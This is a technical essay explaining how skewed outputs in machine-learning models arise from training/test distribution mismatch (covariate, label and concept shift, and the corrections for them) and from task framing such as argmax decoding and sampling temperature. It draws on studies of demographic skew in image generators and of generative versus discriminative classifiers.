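# Distribution mismatch and task framing as separate causes of skew in generative and discriminative models

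## What a skewed output is measured against

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its outputs are skewed when their make-up differs systematically from a stated baseline, as when an image generator's pictures of a profession show a smaller share of women than the profession employs. People usually suspect the examples, often correctly, but a model trained on good examples can still produce skewed outputs because of the task it was given.

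In an invented example, 30% of the pictures captioned "surgeon" in an image generator's training data show women. The generator has learned this exactly, so it assigns a probability of 0.30 to a woman under that caption. Yet when people type "surgeon", 98 of every 100 pictures it returns show men. The training data account for 70 of those men but not the other 28.

### Distributions and two kinds of model

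A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to one. For the gender of the person in a surgeon picture (in two categories, as in the image studies below), the generator's distribution is woman 0.30, man 0.70. These probabilities are conditional because they hold only when the caption is "surgeon". Suppose the training data contain 10,000 pictures, 4,000 of them of women, and that 500 carry the caption "surgeon", of which 150 show women. The plain probability of a woman is then 0.40. The conditional probability p(woman | surgeon), where the bar means "given", is 150 out of 500, or 0.30. Reversing the two terms gives a very different probability, since p(surgeon | woman) is 150 out of 4,000, or less than 0.04.

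*Algorithmic bias*, a philosophical survey by Fazelpour and Danks (2021), describes the usual way to build a model from such data. Developers fit the model on one portion, the training set, and then check it on a portion it has not seen, the test set. This check catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it catches few problems with the data itself, because both portions normally come from the same dataset. A good test score doesn't show whether that dataset resembles the setting where the model will be used.

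A discriminative model learns the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). For example, a classifier might take a photograph and return "surgeon, 0.8". It doesn't learn what photographs look like in general, so it can't produce one. A generative model learns the distribution of the data, and people can draw new examples from it. That distribution may be p(x), pictures of any kind; p(x | y), pictures given a caption; or p(x, y), pictures and captions together. The surgeon generator, which makes pictures from a caption, models p(x | y).

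It is tempting to go on and say that discriminative models classify and generative models create. But a generative model can classify perfectly well. Take one that has learned what pictures of surgeons and pictures of nurses look like, and show it someone in a mask and scrubs. Say that pictures like this make up 6% of its surgeon pictures and 2% of its nurse pictures, and that nurse pictures outnumber surgeon pictures three to one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label:

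p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The numerator is 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015 for "surgeon" and 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 for "nurse", so each label has a probability of one half. This calculation classifies a photograph with a generative model, which can also produce photographs. A language model that marks essays as pass or fail is likewise a generative model used for classification. The kind of model and the kind of task need separate names because the first doesn't determine the second.

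### Three baselines

To call an output biased is to leave the sentence unfinished until someone adds what it deviates from. Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, at its most neutral, as systematic deviation in a model's output, performance or impact relative to some norm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, turn this into a subtraction. For an attribute C, such as "shows a woman",

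bias(C) = P_observed(C) − P_reference(C)

where the first term is the attribute's share in the outputs (or in the data) and the second is its share in an ideal reference distribution. The formula is trivial, and nearly all the disagreement is about what to put in the second term.

Researchers mostly measure skew against one of three baselines. The first is the training data, in which case a skew means that the model has departed from its examples. The second is the population of people or cases that the outputs are supposed to represent, such as working surgeons. The third is an ideal, most often parity, meaning an equal share for each group. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, draw almost the same division between the world according to data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. Parity is only one candidate for that last world. *On the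 Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that Mitchell and colleagues never define it, and that nobody can say what the world ought to look like without a philosophical argument. A head count can establish the other two baselines, but treating a match with either as good enough is still a value judgement.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the direction in which a model's output appears skewed. For *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected 250 pictures of North American eye doctors from each of four image generators in September 2024 and had two reviewers record the apparent gender of each person. Of the 1,000 pictures, 69% showed men. Men make up 73% of ophthalmologists in the United States and 71% in Canada, so the pictures slightly understate how male the profession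 is, yet the share of men is 19 points above parity. Gandhi and colleagues say the two standards are not interchangeable, because the workforce figure suits a picture meant to portray the profession as it is, while parity suits a picture that shapes people's sense of who belongs in it.

The pooled figure flatters the generators, though. Split by product, and with the two subtractions done, the results look like this:

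| Generator | Men in pictures | Against US workforce (73%) | Against parity (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 84% | +11 points | +34 points |
| DALL·E 3 | 79% | +6 points | +29 points |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 57% | −16 points | +7 points |
| Firefly Image 3 | 54% | −19 points | +4 points |
| All four | 69% | −4 points | +19 points |

The generators' average is closer to the workforce than any single generator is. Of the four, Firefly is the furthest from the workforce and the closest to parity, while DALL·E 3 is the closest to the workforce but 29 points from parity. Which one is "least biased" therefore depends on whether bias is measured against the workforce or against parity.

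Even "the population" can mean more than one group. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared 1,900 DALL·E 2 pictures of American doctors with both the physician workforce and current residents, the doctors still in specialist training. Where a profession's younger members include more women than its older ones, a set of pictures can match one group but not the other. Sometimes the choice of group hardly matters. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared pictures of doctors from two generators with the NHS England workforce, which is 47% male. The pictures were 82% male, far above both the workforce figure and parity. Neither generator produced any female trauma and orthopaedic surgeons.

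That last result resembles the invented case, but it doesn't include the share of women in the training pictures, which is what makes the invented case informative. Neither that comparison nor the one by Gandhi and colleagues measures the training data, which is hard to do for large generators. Zhang and colleagues note that LAION-5B, the very large image collection behind Stable Diffusion, has no explicit labels for attributes such as gender, so researchers have to search it for a relevant subset, and that search may be biased.

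When the training share is known, some of the argument about ideals drops out. Subtract the bias of the data from the bias of the outputs and the reference term cancels:

(P_outputs − P_reference) − (P_data − P_reference) = P_outputs − P_data

People who disagree about what share of surgeons should be women can therefore still agree on how far a generator's outputs are from its data. For the invented generator, women make up 30% of the data and 2% of the outputs. The outputs are 48 points short of parity, of which 20 were already in the data and 28 appeared afterwards. Someone whose ideal is 40% would put the total at 38 points and the inherited part at 10, which leaves the same 28.

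### Statistical and moral bias

None of these subtractions shows that anything is unfair. Fazelpour and Danks distinguish statistical bias from moral bias with the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. The predictions are statistically biased if they differ systematically from the record of past students, and morally biased if, say, they depend on a student's gender in an illegitimate way. Either can occur without the other. If racism held back some past students, a model that reproduces the record accurately has no statistical bias relative to that record but perpetuates the injustice. Some standard repairs, such as altering the historical data to look more like what they should have been, work by deliberately introducing a statistical bias.

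The term "statistical bias" can mislead here, because Mitchell and colleagues use it for a mismatch between the data and the world, caused by unrepresentative sampling or bad measurement, whereas the student example compares predictions with the data. They contrast it with "societal bias", an accurate record of an objectionable state of affairs. In their example, a lender could hold representative and correct figures for applicants' incomes, and the figures would still show that women systematically earned less.

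Whether a skew in a word embedding is a moral problem depends largely on how the embedding is used. A word embedding is a model that turns each word into a list of numbers, with words that appear in similar contexts placed close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested a widely used embedding built from web text. Their test takes two sets of target words (such as engineer and scientist against nurse and librarian) and two sets of attribute words (male and female terms). It measures whether one target set lies closer to one attribute set, then estimates how often randomly reshuffling the words would give a difference as large. They found many of the associations that psychologists find in people. Some, like those about insects and flowers, were morally neutral, those about race and gender were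 troubling, and some accurately reflected how men and women are distributed over careers and first names.

The embedding may therefore be close to unbiased as a record of how people have written. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues that a measurement is biased only insofar as it is presented as a measure of something else. A scholar counting male and female characters in three centuries of novels would want the gender associations left in. An employer who used the same numbers to measure professionalism, scoring résumés by how close their words are to "career" words, would mark women down for their first names.

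### Data, task and imperfect learning

Once a baseline is fixed, we can ask what caused a skew. Distribution mismatch causes skew when people test or use a model on a distribution that differs from the one it learned from. Task framing causes skew when the required output or the scoring favours some outcomes beyond their share in what the model learned, as when a program always returns the most likely option.

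Much public argument has recognised only the first. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts a dispute from June 2020 over a tool that sharpens blurred photographs and had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied in a tweet that such systems are biased when their data are biased. He said this one made everyone look white because it had learned from mainly white faces, and that training it on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Perhaps nobody should rely on the exact wording of a tweet, but it describes data that were mainly white and outputs that were all white. The data explain the direction of the skew, but a collection with some non-white faces doesn't by itself explain an output with none, just as a 30% share of the data doesn't by itself explain a 2% share of the output.

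In Stinson's counterexample, which involves no machine learning, school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers, so children at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks. Most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was correct, so there was no error in the data to fix. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise treats the idea that data is the only source of bias as a myth, and lists the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, as another. A loss function that counts all errors equally can lead to a model that works well for the majority and poorly for a small group.

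The same entry lists overfitting and underfitting, which belong to a third cause of skew, imperfect learning, that is easy to confuse with the other two. The model may have got the distribution wrong because of too little capacity, too little training or a flaw in its design. Its outputs would then be skewed even if the data matched the world and the task were a plain random draw. The invented case assumes that the model learned the distribution correctly, but we can't assume this in real cases.

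Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating the skew that a generator itself adds. They trained generators from scratch on two collections with labelled attributes, one of celebrity faces and one of clothes. The generators produced pictures without captions or guidance, so neither a badly matched prompt nor a preference for typical images could affect the results. The researchers then used the same trained classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a set of held-out real ones, and compared the share with each attribute. For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses or baldness, the average gap was as low as about 0.7 percentage points on faces and 1.0 on clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, it was never below 3.3 on faces and 4.7 on clothes. Sampling noise was too small to explain the gaps. A smaller version of the same generator and an older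 design, BigGAN, both drifted further than the large version, although BigGAN's pictures scored about as well on the usual quality measure.

These gaps are far smaller than the 28 points of the surgeon case, though they are averages over many attributes from two collections, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to other settings. Part of the gap also comes from the classifier used to measure it. Its boundary between "smiling" and "not smiling" falls where many faces lie close together, so a slight drift in the generated faces moves many of them across it. Few faces lie near the boundary between glasses and no glasses, so a drift of the same size changes few classifications.

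## How training and test distributions come to differ

To pin down how a training distribution differs from the distribution in use, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y into two factors, which works in either order:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Let p stand for the training distribution and q for the distribution in use. When q(x, y) differs from p(x, y), researchers name the mismatch after the factor that changed.

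### Three shifts

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe a program that estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT scan. Suppose the researchers excluded grainy scans from the training set, but the hospital that uses the program has to accept them. The mix of scans then differs between the training set and the hospital, but a given scan still indicates the same tumour volume in both.

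In label shift, the share of each label, p(y), changes, while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained on a year of chest X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. In January it starts flagging 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but far more people have it. The change in p(y) also changes p(y | x), so a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during the outbreak than before it.

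Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) that a new p(y) can't account for. If a medical body lowers the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, patients' test results stay the same, but some now carry a different label. Dockès and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a CT scan reading equals the tumour's volume plus the patient's dose of contrast agent, plus noise. In an invented example, a model trained only on patients who received a dose of 3 estimates a volume of 5 from a reading of 8. For a patient who received a dose of 1, that estimate is too small, because the same reading means a volume of 7.

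Labels are usually harder to get than inputs, because somebody has to make the diagnosis, so it is useful to know which shifts can be detected without them. Covariate shift can be detected by comparing the old inputs with the new ones. Label shift can also be detected without labels, under certain conditions. Lipton and colleagues prove that if p(x | y) is fixed, the training data include every class and the classifier can tell the classes apart at least roughly, then the label shares have changed exactly when the shares of the classifier's outputs have changed. A pure concept shift, like the new definition of diabetes, cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Detecting it takes new labels, and more of them than detecting label shift does. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that a check for label shift only has to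 establish how common each label is, whereas a check for concept shift has to establish which labels go with which inputs.

Unlabelled data can also show that something has changed without showing what. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and that 90% of those with pneumonia cough, against 10% of everyone else. About 11% of all patients then have a cough. One week the figure rises to 18%. If this is label shift, pneumonia has risen to 10% of patients and half of the people coughing have it. If it is covariate shift, because the clinic has begun to take in more people with coughs, a patient with a cough is as likely to have pneumonia as before, and only 1.6% of all patients have it. The cough rate fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how patients came to the clinic.

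### Selection and reporting bias

Many mismatches originate in how people collected the data. Selection bias arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter the data. Dockès and colleagues cite a 2017 contest to predict from a CT scan whether someone would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The data included only smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In a hospital that sees all kinds of patients, another disease could produce the features that the winning program uses to predict cancer. Even a test on independently collected data may miss such problems, because if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them.

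The kind of shift depends on which variable the selection is based on. Dropping grainy scans selects on the input and produces covariate shift. Recruiting equal numbers of patients and healthy people for a study selects on the label and produces label shift. Selecting on something that affects the scan but isn't among the inputs, such as the contrast dose, changes p(y | x).

Reporting bias is related to selection bias and affects text. People tend not to state the obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, roughly that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Hardly anyone writes "yellow banana", because readers will assume yellow. Suppose that 90% of the bananas people come across are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. Then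 69% of the bananas whose colour is mentioned in the text are green. A language model that reproduced this text exactly would have no skew relative to its training data, but a very large skew relative to the bananas people come across.

Those percentages are invented, and the measured effect is smaller. The study of colour words found that people mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. On all but one of its measures, colour shares estimated from text also matched the true shares less closely for objects with one typical colour. Caption writers also mention colour less often for these objects, which is one reason captions can differ from the prompts people type into an image generator.

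### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Label shift has an exact remedy that needs no retraining. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label in use:

q(y | x) = q(x | y) × q(y) / q(x)

Under label shift q(x | y) equals p(x | y), and Bayes' rule for the training distribution gives p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y). Substituting this into the first equation,

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × [q(y) / p(y)] × [p(x) / q(x)]

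The last bracket doesn't contain y. It scales every label's probability by the same amount, so it drops out once we make the probabilities add up to one. That leaves

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In practice, someone multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the ratio of that label's share in use to its share in training, and then rescales.

If a disease affects 50% of the patients in the training data but 10% of those in the clinic, a patient's score of 0.80 rescales to a probability of illness of about 0.31. The term for "ill" becomes 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.16, the term for "healthy" becomes 0.20 × 0.90 / 0.50 = 0.36, and the rescaled probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36).

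Counting patients gives the same answer. In balanced data, a score of 0.80 means that scans like this one are four times as common among the ill as among the healthy, say 4% against 1%. Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 100 are ill, and 4 of them have such a scan. Of the 900 healthy patients, 9 have one. So 4 of the 13 patients with such a scan are ill, a proportion of 0.31. A clinic that treats everyone above 0.50 would treat this patient on the raw score but not on the corrected one. A patient would need a raw score of 0.90 to reach a corrected score of 0.50.

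*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical image-classification tasks, illustrates the harm from these shifts with a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. If 50 of 100 cases are malignant, it flags 45 cases, and 40 of those are malignant. If only 10 of 100 are malignant, it flags 17, and 8 of those are malignant. The classifier distinguishes malignant from benign cases as well as before, but fewer than half of its flags are now correct.

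The correction requires q(y), the new prevalence, which the clinic may not know. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from the classifier's outputs alone. Under label shift the classifier's error rates stay the same, so if π is the unknown prevalence, the share of patients it flags must be 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π). The classifier flags 17% of the clinic's patients, so π = 0.10. With more than two classes, each class has its own equation. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to cases of each true class. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes, the equations have no unique solution.

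This estimate works even when the classifier's probabilities are badly off, but correcting individual scores does not. If a score of 0.80 didn't correspond to an 80% probability in the training data, applying the right ratio won't turn it into a meaningful 0.31. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore recommends calibrating the model on held-out training data before adapting it to the new prevalence. When the classes are easy to separate, calibration and correction matter little, because a score of 0.999 only falls to 0.991.

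This correction is reliable only if p(x | y) has stayed the same. Lipton and colleagues obtained accurate estimates and better predictions in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, but they created the shifts by resampling the data in a way that kept p(x | y) fixed. In a real outbreak, people might hear the news and come to the clinic earlier, with milder symptoms. Both p(y) and p(x | y) would then change, and the formula corrects only for the change in p(y).

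### Reweighting when the inputs change

The usual tool for covariate shift is importance weighting, which gives each training example a weight of q(x) / p(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. The average loss in use is the sum over all inputs of q(x) × loss(x), which equals the sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x). The weighted average loss over training examples therefore estimates the average loss in use.

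Suppose 80 of 100 training patients are young and 20 are old, while 60% of the clinic's patients are old. Giving each young patient a weight of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 and each old patient a weight of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 makes the training set match the clinic's age mix. However, the 20 old patients then account for 60% of the total weight, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted patients provide about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

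If the training data contain no old patients, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. Reweighting cannot add women to it. The model will still return a prediction for a woman, but that prediction rests on the assumption that she resembles the men. The correction for label shift has the same limit because it divides by p(y), so it needs some examples of every class.

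Importance weighting can also make a good model worse. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smokes, using 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 participants whose age distribution could differ from that of the training set. Weighting helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Covariate shift does not change p(y | x), so a flexible model that has learned the right answer for every age needs no correction, and the weights only add noise. A linear model cannot fit every age equally well, and the weights improve its fit for the ages most common in the test data. Dockès and colleagues also tried removing the effect of age from the inputs, which made predictions worse in every configuration because it removed useful information too.

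### Balanced data and matched data

In the disease example, the training set is balanced, with half of its patients ill, but it is badly mismatched to the clinic, where only 10% are ill. An imbalanced training set with 10% ill patients would match the clinic. Data composition is a property of the training set alone, whereas mismatch also depends on where the classifier is used. If the developers moved the classifier to a specialist ward where half of the patients are ill, the same balanced training set would match.

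Training data can also be imbalanced and differ from the test data at the same time. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers released 3,095 training images, of which 158, or 5%, showed abnormal growths. They then scored the software of 11 teams at a ratio of 100 normal images to each abnormal one, about what doctors see in routine check-ups. Several teams did well at ranking abnormal images above normal ones, but for most of them only a small share of the flagged images were abnormal. For example, at that ratio, software that finds 90% of growths and wrongly flags 5% of normal images will raise 500 false alarms for every 90 correct ones.

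The training and test data in that contest differed in more than prevalence. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, and removing patients' identities had left compression marks on some of them. The validation and test images came from 12 hospitals and had no such marks. So p(x | y) had probably shifted as well, in which case the formula for label shift would not have fully corrected the mismatch.

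Developers often balance training data, hoping that a model will learn rare outcomes better. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tipping the Balance*, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions with a 1:1 ratio, made by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or generating artificial rare cases between real ones. The test data kept the original proportions. Balancing lowered scores on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their probabilities were less accurate. This is the expected effect of label shift, which balancing creates by changing the proportions of outcomes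 in the training data but not in the test data.

Lipton and colleagues nevertheless advise people to build a balanced dataset when they can choose which examples to label and don't know how common each class will be when the model is used. This is compatible with Andersen and colleagues' position, because Lipton and colleagues mean collecting more real examples of rare classes and then correcting for prevalence, whereas Andersen and colleagues duplicated or discarded examples they already had and made no correction. Copying the records of the same 50 sick patients ten times adds no new information about sickness. Someone who has already balanced the data should at least correct the scores afterwards, though Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which standard recalibration didn't fully undo the damage.

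### Generative and discriminative classifiers under shift

A generative classifier that applies Bayes' rule, as in the example of the masked figure in scrubs, keeps the prior p(y) separate from p(x | y). After a label shift, a user can therefore replace the prior with q(y) and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This convenience is little reason to prefer generative classifiers, because the correction derived above makes the same adjustment for a discriminative model with calibrated scores. Any real advantage would have to come from differences in what the two kinds of model learn about x.

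Statisticians first compared generative and discriminative models on how much data they need. In *Generative or Discriminative*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trace the question to Bradley Efron, who in 1975 compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with discriminant analysis, a generative one that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. In 2001 Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features as independent within each class. They found that the generative method learns faster from few examples, while the discriminative one reaches a lower error with many. The theory assumes linear models, independent features, and training and test data from the same distribution.

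Kasa and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in transformers. They trained five kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, at three model sizes and with anything from 128 examples to the full data, for a total of 2,835 runs. Generative classifiers beat the discriminative one when the models had 12 layers and few training examples, but one-layer generative classifiers didn't at any amount of data. The researchers also randomly deleted words from the test sentences until a model's score dropped by 10%. This took deleting 51% of the words for the large discriminative model, 38% for the generative model that predicts text word by word, and 54% for a generative diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words. Random deletion is a rather artificial kind of shift, and the researchers say their findings may not carry over to covariate or concept shift.

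The claim that generative classifiers withstand shift is mostly about shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, so a classifier for blond hair can do well by treating "man" as evidence of "not blond", but it then fails on the blond men. Researchers measure this failure with worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut feature, and report the lowest group accuracy.

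Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that discriminative training encourages models to rely on shortcuts. Once a shortcut lets the model classify most examples confidently, the loss on them is close to zero, so further training does little to improve its features. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it can't rely on the shortcut alone. They compared generative classifiers with four discriminative methods, three of them designed to counter shortcuts, and trained all the models from scratch. The table gives worst-group accuracy under shift, except for the tissue slides, where it gives accuracy on slides from a hospital not in the training data.

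| Benchmark | Standard classifier | Best of the four discriminative methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds against land or water) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

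The generative classifier leads on all five, by anywhere from half a point on CelebA to 46 points on Waterbirds. On the image tasks it was also much larger, with 395 million parameters against 26 million for the smallest discriminative network. Li and colleagues tried larger discriminative networks on Waterbirds to check whether size explained the lead, but this didn't help. On CivilComments they trained the same network both ways. Generative training raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary test data from 91.4% to 79.8%.

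They also found that the advantage disappears under some conditions. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and many features of pure noise, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature noisier, raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. A generative classifier relies most on the features that are most consistently associated with the label, which may not be the ones we want it to use.

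Low sensitivity to shift can also come with low accuracy. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). On a popular dataset, models can guess the answer about 70% of the time from the hypothesis alone, because the hypotheses contain tell-tale words. They trained a model to generate the premise given the hypothesis and a label. In Bayes' rule, this model needs a prior for the label given the hypothesis. The shortcut enters through that prior, and they replaced it with equal probabilities.

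Replacing the generative model's learned prior worked as intended. With the replacement, the model scored 70.8% on ordinary test data and 73.2% on a hard set where guessing from the hypothesis fails. With the learned prior, it scored 84.4% and 67.2%, which shows how much of its reliance on the shortcut came from the prior. The discriminative model fell from 90.8% to 81.0%, but it was still almost 8 points more accurate on the hard set than the generative model with the replaced prior, so choosing by the size of the drop alone would have meant choosing the less accurate model.

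Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, dispute the claim. They argue that comparing discriminant analysis with logistic regression mixes up the objective with the method of fitting, because discriminant analysis has an exact formula for its best fit and makes assumptions that suit simulated bell curves. They instead trained two small neural networks, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using the same optimiser and the same kind of simulated data. The discriminative network had the better worst-group accuracy at every amount of data. As they added noise features, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's barely fell. A pair of small transformers gave the same ranking.

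For a test on text, the researchers had a language model rewrite film reviews so that, in the training data, most of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most of the negative ones were in mock-Shakespearean English. In the test data, they assigned the styles at random. When 90% of the training reviews followed the pattern, GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, had a worst-group accuracy close to zero, while BERT, a discriminative model, had about 27%. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective, as the researchers acknowledge.

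Both papers reason from the fact that a generative classifier must model the whole input. Li and colleagues conclude that it can't learn only the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues point out that the shortcut becomes part of what each class looks like, so the classifier can't ignore it. Both are true, and which effect matters more depends on how reliable the other features are and how well the model learns them.

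The conflict is sharpest on CivilComments, which both groups used. Kasa and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2 with the label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The model in the last row learned to predict the text and then the label, so it can classify in a single pass by predicting p(y | x) directly. It beats BERT at the medium and large sizes. Li and colleagues got 35.4% with the same arrangement, no better than plain discriminative training and far below their generative classifier.

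Part of the disagreement may come from how each group chose its final models. Li and colleagues kept the versions with the best accuracy when toxic and harmless comments were weighted equally. Kasa and colleagues weighted their score by how common each class is, which favors models that do well on the harmless majority. Their small generative model has an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, as does a small model of a quite different type. The simplest explanation is that both classified every comment as harmless. If so, they failed to learn the rare class, which doesn't show that either used mentions of identity as a shortcut. This can't explain the results for the larger models, which do detect some toxic comments, but the text experiments used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the remaining gaps.

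## The same knowledge under three different tasks

Reweighting, recalibration and the choice of training method all aim to make a model's probabilities right for the setting where people use it. Even if they succeed completely, the outputs can still be skewed, because they also depend on what someone decides the model should do with those probabilities.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish three tasks that draw on the same knowledge. In distribution estimation, a model learns from examples how often a source produces each output, and it succeeds when its probabilities equal the source's. In prediction, the model returns one output for each input, and the goal is to minimize average error under some measure, such as the share of wrong answers. In a probability report, which they call second-order prediction, the model outputs a distribution, stated in numbers or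 words.

A predictor often combines a learned distribution with a decision rule that turns the distribution into an output. Two systems can therefore learn the same distribution and still produce very different outputs because their decision rules differ.

### One belief about a coin

Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that lands heads more than half the time. Suppose an observer knows that it lands heads 60% of the time. Her answers will depend on her task, even though her belief about the coin stays the same. If she watches 100 tosses and reports each result, she will say "heads" about 60 times. If she has to predict each toss and wants to be right as often as possible, she will say "heads" all 100 times. If someone asks her how the coin behaves, she will say "60% heads".

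It takes only a few lines to prove that calling heads every time is the most accurate policy. Let p(y) be the probability that the outcome is y, and r(y) the probability that the guesser says y. The guess has no influence on the toss, so

expected accuracy = Σ r(y) × p(y) ≤ Σ r(y) × p_max = p_max

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest outcome, and the last step holds because the r(y) add up to one. The two sides are equal only if the guesser never names anything less likely than the likeliest outcome. Someone who instead says "heads" 60% of the time, to match the coin, is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, against 60% for "heads" every time. Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add some randomness to such guesses anyway.

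A probability report carries no such incentive to exaggerate, provided the scoring is suitable. Under the Brier score, someone who states q for an event of probability p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. The observer does best by stating exactly what she believes.

### The surgeon example with matched data

Assume now that 30% of real surgeons are women, the same share as in the hypothetical image generator's training pictures, so there is no distribution mismatch. A picture counts as a match if the surgeon in it has the same gender as a real surgeon picked at random.

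| Decision rule | Women in the pictures | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 30% | 58% |
| Draws at temperature 0.5 | 15.5% | 64% |
| Draws at temperature 0.22 | 2% | 69% |
| Single best guess | 0% | 70% |

Random draws match in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of cases, while always guessing a man, which is the best strategy, matches in 70%. A probability report would give the 30% figure without a picture.

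The middle rows use temperature, a setting T that reshapes a distribution before the draw:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all outcomes and makes the new probabilities add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.09 and 0.49 before rescaling, and women's share is 0.09 / 0.58, or 15.5%. As T approaches zero, the draws approach the single best guess. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and at T = 2 women would appear in about 40% of the pictures.

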